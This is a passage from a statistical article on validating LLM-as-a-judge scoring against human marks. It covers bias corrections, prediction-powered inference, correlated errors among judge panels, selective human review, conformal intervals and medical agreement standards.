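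In the first three rows, the average is good but errors on single cases are much larger. The Linux exam is the most convincing example, because it has many answers and three instructors who agreed closely. The electronics quiz has far wider limits but few students and only one lecturer. Its upper limit could plausibly lie between 11 and 28 points by the formula for the precision of limits, and even 11 points would be large compared with a bias of 0.2.

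The interview study is too small to establish much about GPT-5 Pro, whose upper limit could be anywhere from 1 to 18 points, or to confirm the apparently good agreement of GPT-o1 Pro. Claude's agreement on the 20 exams is measured more precisely, with an upper limit between 1.5 and 2.6 marks, but that interval doesn't account for the marks AlGhamdi changed. The medical answers provide the strongest evidence of good agreement, although kappa doesn't show which errors matter.

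Newer models have since replaced most of these judges and may make smaller errors. For example, Perš and colleagues found much larger errors with the older GPT-4o than with GPT-5.2. But a newer model isn't always more accurate on single cases. GPT-5 Pro's judgments were further from the physicians' than GPT-o1 Pro's were. The task and the prompt also affect the errors, so a newer model's accuracy on one exam is limited evidence of its accuracy on another.

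## When is it enough for a judge to be right on average?

A judge can be wrong about many answers and still be good enough to rank two chatbots, estimate what share of a company's automated replies are wrong, or show whether that share is falling.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones. If 40% of system A's answers and 50% of system B's are acceptable, the judge passes

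A: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%

B: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

The judge ranks the systems correctly, although 14% of its verdicts on A and 15% on B are wrong. The gap it reports is the true gap multiplied by 0.7, the difference between its two pass rates. If those rates are the same for both systems, the judge makes the gap look smaller but can't reverse it. The same is true of one system's trend over time.

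Judges are also cheap enough to run on large samples. With 10,000 answers per system, the standard error of the reported gap is 0.7 points, so a gap of 7 points is unmistakable. If people marked 100 answers per system perfectly, the standard error would be 7 points on a true gap of 10. A large sample of imperfect verdicts can therefore rank systems better than a small sample of perfect ones. This is also why correlations are often much higher across systems than across cases.

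### Correcting a pass rate

The judge understates A's pass rate by 2 points and B's by 5. Someone who needs the actual rates can use the correction described earlier, (reported rate − f) / (r − f), where r is the share of good answers the judge passes and f is the share of bad answers it passes. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. For system A, it gives (38 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 40%, although 14% of the individual verdicts are still wrong.

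In practice, people have to estimate r and f from labelled answers, and dividing by r − f magnifies any error in those estimates. Suppose people label 200 of A's answers and find 80 good and 120 bad. If the judge has marked so many other answers that chance barely affects the reported rate, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(0.4² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 80 + 0.6² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 120) / 0.7 = 3.5 points

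But the share of good answers among the 200 labelled ones also has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the team could have learned just as much without the judge.

The formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* imply that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to beat the labels alone, even in the most favourable case. Seven judges were tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

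### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction usually makes better use of the labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average over a large set of cases and subtract the bias measured on a small labelled set:

estimate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's score − human score) on the labelled set

The 95% confidence interval is

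estimate ± 1.96 × √(spread² / n + s² / N)

Here n is the number of labelled cases, N is the number in the large set, and s is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. When N is very large, the second term is close to zero, so the width of the interval depends on the spread of the judge's errors. Random errors on individual cases don't bias the corrected average, but they determine how many human labels are needed.

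Without a judge, the standard deviation of the human scores would replace the spread of the differences. The method therefore saves labels only if the judge's differences from the human scores vary less than the human scores themselves. For the eight essays, the standard deviation is 2.45 points for the human scores and 2.07 for the differences. With that judge, 100 labelled essays would be as informative as about 140 without it.

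A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, chosen to make the standard error as small as possible. A poor judge gets a weight near zero and does little harm. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, and N now counts all the cases the judge scored, including the labelled ones, the labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. Correlation is the right measure here, despite its weakness as evidence of agreement, because the labelled sample takes care of the bias.

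The table compares the methods for system A, with 200 labels and a very large number of judged answers.

| Method | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Pass-rate correction | 3.5 points | About 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 points | 344 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 points | About 400 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the third method has lower variance than the second in large samples, provided the labelled cases are a random sample.

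### How many labels a judge can save

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge this way only if ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and considers the judge not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. At a correlation of 0.69, the median in the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues compared, 100 labels would be worth at most about 190. The gain is smaller when the judged set is small. With 30 labels, 300 judged cases and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of 17 labels.

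The judge is least useful when the models it evaluates are as good as it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences between chatbots' answers. If each side wins about half the time, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the human ones is 0.37, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's would be about as informative as 115 human labels alone.

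Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler way to use the judge's scores in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sort the cases into ten bands by score, have people label the same share of each band, and average the human labels, weighting each band by its size. Adding the best correction they tried in their main comparisons reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. System A would have two bands, the answers the judge passed and those it failed, and the standard error would be 2.5 points, the same as with PPI++. People can also label more cases where the judge predicts human ratings poorly, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends.

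The pass-rate correction still has one advantage, since it can reuse old labels when the share of acceptable answers changes. Suppose 40% of system A's answers were acceptable when a team labelled them, and 70% are acceptable now. The judge passes 59% of the new answers. Prediction-powered inference would add back the old bias of 2 points and give 61%, while the pass-rate correction gives (59 − 10) / 70, or 70%. Reusing the labels this way works only if r and f have stayed the same.

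### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to estimate the quality of new models without labelling their output. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid.

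Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The table shows each method's largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
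| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 points |

The regression assumes that the share of a model's feedback that a judge passes is

g × r + (1 − g) × f

where g is the model's true share of valid feedback, and r and f are the judge's pass rates for valid and invalid feedback. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. A computer finds the values that fit best while keeping them close to those from the human labels. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the fit tended to accept the judges' inflated estimates.

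The figure of 1.2 points isn't quite comparable with the others. Each regression was fitted on five of the six labelled models and tested on the sixth, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, not the largest of six. The models were also very similar. Guessing that the sixth model was as good as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average, without using any judge. The regression does better than that, but by less than the fall from 17.6 to 1.2 suggests.

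The judges are also much less useful for deciding whether a single piece of feedback is valid. If 7.5% of the feedback is invalid and a judge passes 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid, showing students only what it passes would reduce the invalid share only from 7.5% to 6%.

### Judges that underrate better models

These uses of averages are unreliable when the judge's errors depend on which system it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

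Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The invented example below shows why, using a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Right, and so is the judge | 55 | 75 |
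| Wrong, with the same answer as the judge | 9 | 3 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 78 |

The weaker model gains 9 points for mistakes it shares with the judge and loses 5 on questions that it got right and the judge got wrong. The stronger model gains 3 points and loses 15 in the same way. The measured gap between the models is therefore 14 points, when the true gap is 30.

This also distorts trends, because a rise in a model's true score from 90 to 100 would look like a rise from 78 to 80. A judge with a reliable answer key should have less of this problem, because it doesn't have to solve the questions itself.

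Replacing the judge partway through can also distort a trend. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that a new judge can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. Running the new judge on the old answers separates the effect of changing the judge from the effect of changes in the answers.

### A correction that made the comparison worse

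The pass-rate correction can magnify this kind of error. Suppose 40% of the answers from both A and C are acceptable, but C writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 20% of C's unacceptable answers and only 10% of A's. The judge then passes 38% of A's answers and 44% of C's. If a team corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A, it gets 40% for A and 48.6% for C, so the false gap grows from 6 points to 8.6.

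In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the gap each method estimated with each of two judges.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
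| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges put the wrong model ahead, and sharing one set of error rates made this worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left confidence intervals about 100 points wide. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, as the difference between r and f was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

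PPI++ was the only method to rank the models correctly, but it overstated the gap between them by about 10 points. It overstated the gap with both judges, which suggests that the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma.

Fiedler advises reporting r and f separately for each model, with the uncertainty of the difference between models. This check is useful but can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, it found no clear difference between the two models, yet both judges' raw verdicts and the shared correction put Qwen significantly ahead when the models' true accuracy was almost equal.

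### Good agreement, false finding

More data makes a false difference look more certain. With 100 answers each from A and C, the false gap of 6 points is less than one standard error, but with 10,000 each, it is more than eight standard errors.

Arawjo shows this with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human graders had given all four topics almost the same average mark (p = 0.47 for a difference). The averaged scores of six AI judges agreed well with the human marks, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on a labelled sample. But the judges' scores differed between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because they overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those on another.

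Prediction-powered inference with 30 labelled essays per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays to label, the method produced a false finding only 3.7% of the time.

In his simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. One likely reason is that when a judge makes little random error, even a small bias towards one group is easy to detect. Good agreement is therefore not a reason to skip the correction.

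### Panels that repeat the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested panels made by running one judge several times. The votes' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

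If K votes have correlated errors, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1) × correlation)

independent votes would. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04. At 0.68, they are worth 1.3.

Panels of different models also did worse than independent votes would have. In the Singapore data, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had missed 80% of it independently, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. A panel can therefore be unanimous and wrong, and averaging its judgments doesn't remove any bias its members share.

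### The best-scored answer is usually overrated

Errors also stop cancelling out when someone uses the scores to choose between answers. A developer might generate many answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. That answer is likely to be better than average, but the judge has probably overrated it.

Suppose the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the judge's errors are independent of quality, average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or 6.3 points, above the mean. Quality accounts for 1.5² / 2.5², or 36%, of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for 36% of that 6.3-point gap, and error accounts for the other 64%.

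| Answers to choose from | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average | Amount overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The judge has no bias on average across all the answers, but when there are 100 to choose from, it overrates the highest-scoring one by 4 points. Choosing that answer is still better than picking at random, since it is 2.3 points better than average. But its score is a very poor estimate of its quality, and the estimate gets worse as the number of answers grows.

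Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains something that makes the judge add 10 points by mistake. This raises the average score by only 0.1 points, which a validation study could easily miss. But a set of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer, which would usually score highest. Training a model on the judge's scores carries a similar risk, because training favours whatever scores highest.

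### Two questions to ask

A good average isn't enough if anyone will act on a single score, including by using it to filter answers or reward them in training. However, a company that cares only about its total results may accept individual mistakes if the judge's probabilities are moderately calibrated.

The second question is whether the judge's errors could depend on what is being compared. They might if the systems differ in style, length, ability or maker, or if the cases come from different groups of people.

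| Use | Acts on single scores? | Could errors differ? | Is a good average enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating today's failure rate for one system | No | No comparison | Yes, with a correction from randomly chosen labels |
| Ranking models from different companies | No | Yes | Only with labels for each model |
| Tracking progress over several generations of models | No | Yes, especially as models overtake the judge | Only with new labels for each generation |
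| Choosing the best of 20 answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marking an exam | Yes | Yes, between groups of students | No |

A team can answer the first question by considering how it plans to use the scores. Answering the second usually requires human labels for each system or group. If the team can't afford those labels, it can still trust a large gap more than a small one, but the biology example shows that even a 12-point gap can be in the wrong direction.

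## Can the unreliable judgments be found and sent to a person?

A judge that is too inaccurate to mark a whole exam may still be accurate enough to mark part of it. Selective grading keeps the judge's marks on the cases it is likely to get right and sends the rest to people. The share of cases where the judge's mark is kept is called coverage. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among those cases but more work for people.

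Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 1,000 answers, with a confidence for each, and 120 verdicts are wrong.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong verdicts | Coverage if the judge keeps this row and those above | Error rate among kept verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 500 | 20 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 70% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 90% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 12.0% |

People who check the judge's 100 least certain verdicts find 40 errors. They find another 40 in the next 200 verdicts and 20 in the 200 after that. The 500 unchecked verdicts still contain 20 errors.

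To show which verdicts a person should check, a judge's confidence scores must separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated judge that reported 88% confidence in every verdict would give people no way to choose which ones to check.

### Three signals from a single model

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three ways of measuring a judge's confidence. Seven open models decided whether students' science answers met a marking criterion, using three datasets with about 22,700 responses in total. The signals were:

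- stated confidence, a number from 1 to 10 that the model gives with its verdict
- agreement across runs, the share of five runs that gave the majority verdict
- token probability, the probability that the model assigned to "yes" or "no" when it wrote the verdict

The table shows results for the four larger models. The first two columns of figures are averages over the three datasets, and the last shows the range across those datasets. The ranking column is the c-statistic, which is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

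| Signal | Calibration error | Ranking | Coverage at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.14 | 0.63 | 4% to 31% |
| Token probability | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0% to 20% |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0% to 0.4% |

Stated confidence was clearly the best calibrated, but token probability ranked the verdicts slightly better on two of the three datasets. Ranking matters more than calibration for choosing which verdicts to check, because recalibration can correct the confidence scores but not their order. Stated confidence still allowed the most coverage, which depends on how accurate the most confident verdicts are.

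Agreement across runs did badly because 89.5% of the votes were unanimous. The judges were right about 75% of the time. Even if every split vote had been wrong, about 16% of the unanimous ones would have been wrong too, so no agreement threshold could have brought the error rate down to 10%.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues conclude that asking a model for its confidence is a practical way to find reliable grades. Asking takes little compute, but at a 5% error rate the best combination of model and dataset covered only 19.5% of the answers. Stronger judges can probably cover more, and multicalibrated predictors, which also use the topic and the model's reasoning, may better separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The threshold also needs to be chosen carefully, because about 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag very little.

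### Disagreement between models

Different models make partly different mistakes, so comparing them can expose an error that one model would repeat in every run. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 46 students' answers to 130 questions in a programming course. Three small OpenAI models scored each answer 20 times. A mark's certainty was the share of runs that gave the most common score, and a human mark replaced any mark below 70% certainty. The researchers set that threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

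Certainty separated right marks from wrong ones much better when Korthals and colleagues pooled the three models' scores. They report in the published summary that 70% to 90% of the ensemble's grades fell within the range of the human graders' grades. On the four test assignments the figure was 84% to 91%, and no grade was more than 0.4 points outside the range on the ten-point Dutch scale.

Without human review, the median grade on each assignment was at most 0.3 points outside the range, but the worst grade was 3.2 points outside it. A teacher who looked only at typical errors would have missed that student's grade.

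The threshold that suited the ensemble was too lenient for the single models. After review, one of GPT-5-nano's grades was still 1.9 points outside the range, because many of its wrong marks had high certainty.

The ensemble's good results partly reflect the study's design. The researchers simulated the review by inserting marks from the same people whose grades defined the range. The ensemble typically saved 26% to 58% of the grading time, so people still did roughly half the work. The final grades therefore consisted largely of those people's own marks, which would tend to fall inside their range.

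### Marks that don't fit the student

A mark can also look doubtful because it doesn't fit the rest of a student's work. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, had GPT-5 mark the open questions in 342 exams at ETH Zürich. GPT-5's totals averaged 7.89 points and the teaching assistants' averaged 7.35, but the two totals for some exams were far apart. The squared correlation between the totals (R-squared) was 0.85.

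To find doubtful marks, they estimated each student's ability and each item's difficulty, then calculated the probability p that the student would earn the point. The formula has the same form as the educational testing formula that Choi and colleagues applied to judges. All the estimates come from GPT-5's marks, so the method needs no human marks in advance. If GPT-5 gives a score of s, from 0 to 1, the risk of accepting it is the distance between s and p. For example, if a student with a 90% chance of earning a point gets 0, the risk is 0.9.

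| Rule | R-squared | Share of marks left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every mark | 0.85 | None |
| Accept marks with a risk of up to 0.3 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Accept marks with a risk of up to 0.2, unless GPT-5 gave almost no credit | 0.95 | About 70% |

GPT-5 rarely gave partial credit, so under the strictest rule the marks that stand are almost all full points, and people check everything it marked wrong.

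The filter flagged the work of a strong student who made an unexpected sign error. The assistant gave credit for a later step that followed correctly from the wrong result, which GPT-5 was generally unable to do. But the filter accepts errors that match expectations, such as when GPT-5 wrongly gives a strong student an easy point. R-squared also has the weaknesses of correlation, and it doesn't show how many accepted marks are wrong.

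Kortemeyer and colleagues could leave less of the marking to people in earlier physics and chemistry exams. They suspect that many students put little effort into the open questions, which carried few points, and some wrote their answers on the wrong pages. More marking steps and clearer answer areas might therefore help.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives each score an interval that should contain the human score with a chosen probability, such as 95%. (Papers on the subject call this probability "coverage", which here does not mean the share of cases that the judge keeps.) A wide interval could be a reason to send the case to a person.

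Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. For an existing judge, it has four steps:

1. Have people score n cases that the judge has also scored.
2. Calculate the difference between the two scores on each case, ignore the signs, and sort the differences from smallest to largest.
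3. Multiply n + 1 by the chosen probability and round up to get a whole number k.
4. Find the k-th smallest difference, q. The interval for a new case is the judge's score plus and minus q.

For the eight essays, the sorted differences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. For an 80% interval, k is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, rounded up to 8, so q is the eighth smallest difference, 3 points. If the judge gives a new essay 5, the interval runs from 2 to 8. A 95% interval needs the ninth smallest difference, which doesn't exist, so the interval has no limits. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 essays.

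The method works because the difference for a new case from the same population as the labelled ones is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. So the chance that it is no larger than q is at least k / (n + 1), which is at least the chosen probability. Unlike limits of agreement, the method doesn't require normally distributed errors.

This version gives every case an interval of the same width, so it can't pick out the doubtful ones. More elaborate versions use the judge's output to predict where the human score is likely to fall, then use labelled cases to adjust the intervals.

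*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions on ratings from 1 to 5, aiming for intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time. The input was the judge's token probabilities for each possible rating. With GPT-4o mini judging text summaries, one of the best methods gave intervals 0.9 points wide for fluency and 2.6 for coherence. Both contained the human rating about 90% of the time.

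The results were worse for judging reasoning, where each dataset had only about 200 cases. The methods that reached 90% gave intervals 2.9 to 3.9 points wide on a scale four points long. Rounding the endpoints to possible ratings brought some narrower intervals up to 90%, but most of those were still two to three points wide.

A judge can produce a narrow interval without assessing the case well. For fluency, the midpoints of the narrow intervals had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human ratings, which suggests that those ratings varied little. A judge that gave every summary the usual rating might have had intervals almost as narrow. Replacing GPT-4o mini's fluency scores with the midpoints cut the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44 but raised the rank correlation only from 0.22 to 0.33, so most of the improvement probably came from removing bias.

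*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges. The method averages their endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others, and then adjusts the result using another set of labelled cases. This adjustment restores the guarantee, which averaging alone would lose. However, judges that share a mistake may also get more weight because they agree with each other.

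### A guarantee for the average case

The probability guaranteed by a conformal interval is an average over cases. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. The guarantee for Liu's combined intervals is also an average.

This can happen in the earlier example of 1,000 essays, where the judge marked 100 second-language students four points too low on average and everyone else slightly too high. With enough labelled essays, the 95% conformal interval would extend about 4.8 points on either side of the judge's mark. It would miss the human mark for about 34% of the second-language students and 2% of the others, which averages out to the intended 5%.

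Ideally, the interval would contain the human score with 95% probability for each case. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that guaranteed it for every possible distribution would have to give intervals of infinite average length, except for inputs that have a real chance of occurring more than once. On a scale with fixed ends, the intervals would have to cover nearly the whole scale.

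Labelled cases can't show for certain how people would score a case that differs from all of them, because human scores could follow a different pattern there. This applies to nearly every new essay, since the same text almost never turns up twice.

Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases is hardly easier. One solution is to give every case a 99.5% interval. These intervals miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one group of the minimum size, they would miss at most 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that if any group of at least that size is allowed, no method can do substantially better than these wide intervals.

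The problem is easier if a team names the groups in advance, because it can then calibrate each one separately. In the essay example, the interval would be about 7.3 points either way for second-language students and 4.0 for the others. Correcting each group's bias first would reduce both to 3.9. A team can also assume that similar cases have similar scores, and with enough data it can then approximately achieve the guarantee for each case. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists many recent attempts to get closer to guarantees for specific cases.

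A 95% guarantee over all cases doesn't carry over to selective grading, where a team keeps only the cases with the narrowest intervals. Those intervals may contain the human score less than 95% of the time, so the team has to measure the error rate for those cases separately.

### Errors that look certain

Some errors are as consistent across runs as correct verdicts. Korthals and colleagues repeated their test with three larger models, running each seven times and comparing grades for the whole course. GPT-5 was the most accurate, but its marks were so consistent, whether right or wrong, that review improved them only slightly. AlGhamdi cites Xue and colleagues (2026), who tested five models and found no correlation between consistency across runs and accuracy.

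| Judge | Grades inside the human range, without review | With review | Largest deviation with review | Human grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 0.5 points | About 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 39% | 0.9 points | About 85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0% | 13% | 1.0 points | About 50% |
| All three together | 24% | 96% | 0.3 points | About 40% |

Adding the two weaker models to GPT-5 made the automatic grades much worse but the reviewed grades better. The weaker models disagreed with GPT-5 so often that people had to do about 60% of the work. Even without review, GPT-5's grades alone were never more than 0.6 points outside the range. Korthals and colleagues suggest that such models might make human oversight unnecessary, but a course grade averages many marks, so it can hide large errors on single answers.

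Comparing models doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, as the 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study sometimes did. Asking models which cases are hard may not help either, because their estimates of difficulty matched the experts' poorly in Cong and colleagues' study.

To find out how common such errors are, people have to check a random sample of the verdicts the judge kept. In the example at the start, 20 of the 500 most confident verdicts are wrong. A sample of 50 would contain two of those errors on average, but has a 12% chance of containing none. Checking the sample would also leave most of the 20 errors uncorrected.

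Students can find some of the remaining unreliable marks. Korthals and colleagues suggest showing students the uncertain marks and asking them to grade their own work, with a teacher deciding when the student and the model disagree. Doing this for every mark could also catch errors where the model was confident, although students are more likely to object to marks that are too low than to ones that are too high.

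### What review costs

Checking a verdict is worthwhile if the chance of an error times its cost is greater than the cost of the check. If an error costs eight times as much as a check, and reviewers always mark correctly, they should check every verdict with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. In the example, these are the 300 answers with a confidence of 60% or 80%. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, but reviewers with a fixed amount of time only need to know which verdicts are the most doubtful.

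Reviewers also make mistakes. On the test assignments in the programming course, human graders matched the reference score an estimated 91% to 95% of the time. If reviewers were wrong on 7% of answers, re-marking the 500 most confident verdicts in the example would replace 20 errors with about 35.

The time savings in that study probably overstate what a school would gain. They leave out the time to run the models and to mark the cases used to set the threshold. The simulated reviewers had also marked the answers without seeing the models' scores. A teacher who sees a plausible but wrong score might accept it.

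AlGhamdi gives a review rate of about 17% for the electronics quiz system of Perš and colleagues, close to the 19% for the milder rule on the calculus exam. A low review rate is not in itself a sign of success, because it doesn't measure how many of the remaining marks are wrong.

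## What should a validation report contain?

A validation report should let people decide whether a judge is accurate enough for a particular use. Before anyone looks at the scores, the team should write down that use and the largest error it would accept on a single case. *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* (Gerke, 2020) compared seven lists of what to report alongside limits of agreement and found broad support for setting acceptable limits in advance.

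People often don't set a tolerable difference in advance. Nobody had set one in Gerke's worked example, in which a doctor and a group of radiographers measured the area of a heart chamber on scans of 140 people. The limits were about 2.4 cm² either way, for an average area of 24.1 cm², and Gerke could only judge afterwards whether that was close enough.

### Acceptance rules in medicine

Medical societies and standards bodies have set such limits for many instruments. In this table, percentage error is 1.96 times the spread, divided by the average reference reading.

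| Measurement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pressure in the abdomen | Bias up to 1 mmHg, spread up to 2 mmHg, limits of agreement within ±4 mmHg, percentage error up to 25% |
| Cardiac output (blood pumped per minute) | Percentage error up to 30% |
| Blood pressure, American standard | Bias under 5 mmHg, spread under 8 mmHg, at least 85 people |
| Blood pressure, British grade B | At least 50% of readings within 5 mmHg, 75% within 10 and 90% within 15 |
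| Blood glucose | Readings within 15% of the reference, or within 15 mg/dl at low levels |

The abdominal rule, from the World Society of the Abdominal Compartment Syndrome, requires an instrument to meet conditions on bias, spread and limits of agreement. An instrument with a bias of 1 mmHg and a spread of 2 mmHg would meet the first two but fail the third, because its upper limit would be 4.9 mmHg. To meet all three with that bias, the instrument could have a spread of at most 1.5 mmHg.

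Al-Abassi, Al Saadi and Ahmed (2018), in *Is intra-bladder pressure measurement a reliable indicator for raised intra-abdominal pressure?*, applied the rule to 388 pairs of readings from 21 surgical patients. They subtracted the bladder pressure from the abdominal pressure and found a bias of −0.1 mmHg, a spread of 1.4 and limits of −2.8 and 2.6. They concluded that the bladder reading was acceptable, but did not report the percentage error. Calculated from their figures, it is 33%, which breaks the rule. For pressures above 12 mmHg, where doctors start to worry, it is 19%, which meets the rule. The overall percentage is high mainly because many of the pressures were low.

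Percentage errors are even less suitable for marks. An error of five marks is 12.5% of a mark of 40 and about 6% of a mark of 80, but it may matter equally to both students.

The American blood pressure thresholds, which *Beyond the Cuff* lists, allow large errors in single readings. An unbiased monitor with a spread of 8 mmHg can pass, but if its errors are normally distributed, 21% of its readings are off by more than 10 mmHg. Only 47% are within 5 mmHg, so the monitor would miss the British grade B, which *Improved Measurement of Blood Pressure by Extraction of Characteristic Features* describes. The American thresholds do limit the spread as well as the bias. *PPG2ABP* tested a machine-learning method that estimates blood pressure from a light sensor on the skin, and its systolic estimates met the limit on bias but not the limit on spread.

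An international standard has since replaced both protocols. The current text is ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2018), which also requires 85 people in a general study. ISO amended it in March 2024 and is drafting the next edition.

ISO (2013) tightened the tolerance for glucose meters from 20% to 15%. At least 95% of readings must meet the new tolerance, and 99% must be free of errors large enough to affect the patient's health. An exam board could copy this two-part rule by requiring 95% of marks to be within 10 of the reference and 99% within 20.

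### Allowing for errors in the reference

The rule for cardiac output takes the reference's own errors into account. Odor, Bampoe and Cecconi (2017), in *Cardiac Output Monitoring*, explain that the usual reference method is accurate to about ±20%. If a new method is equally accurate and the errors are independent, the differences between the two should stay within

√(20² + 20²) = 28.3%

which researchers round to 30%. The rule goes wrong when the reference is better or worse than assumed. If the reference is accurate to ±10%, a new method with errors of ±28% can pass. If the reference has errors of ±35%, even a perfect new method will fail. Odor and colleagues therefore want each study to measure the precision of its own reference.

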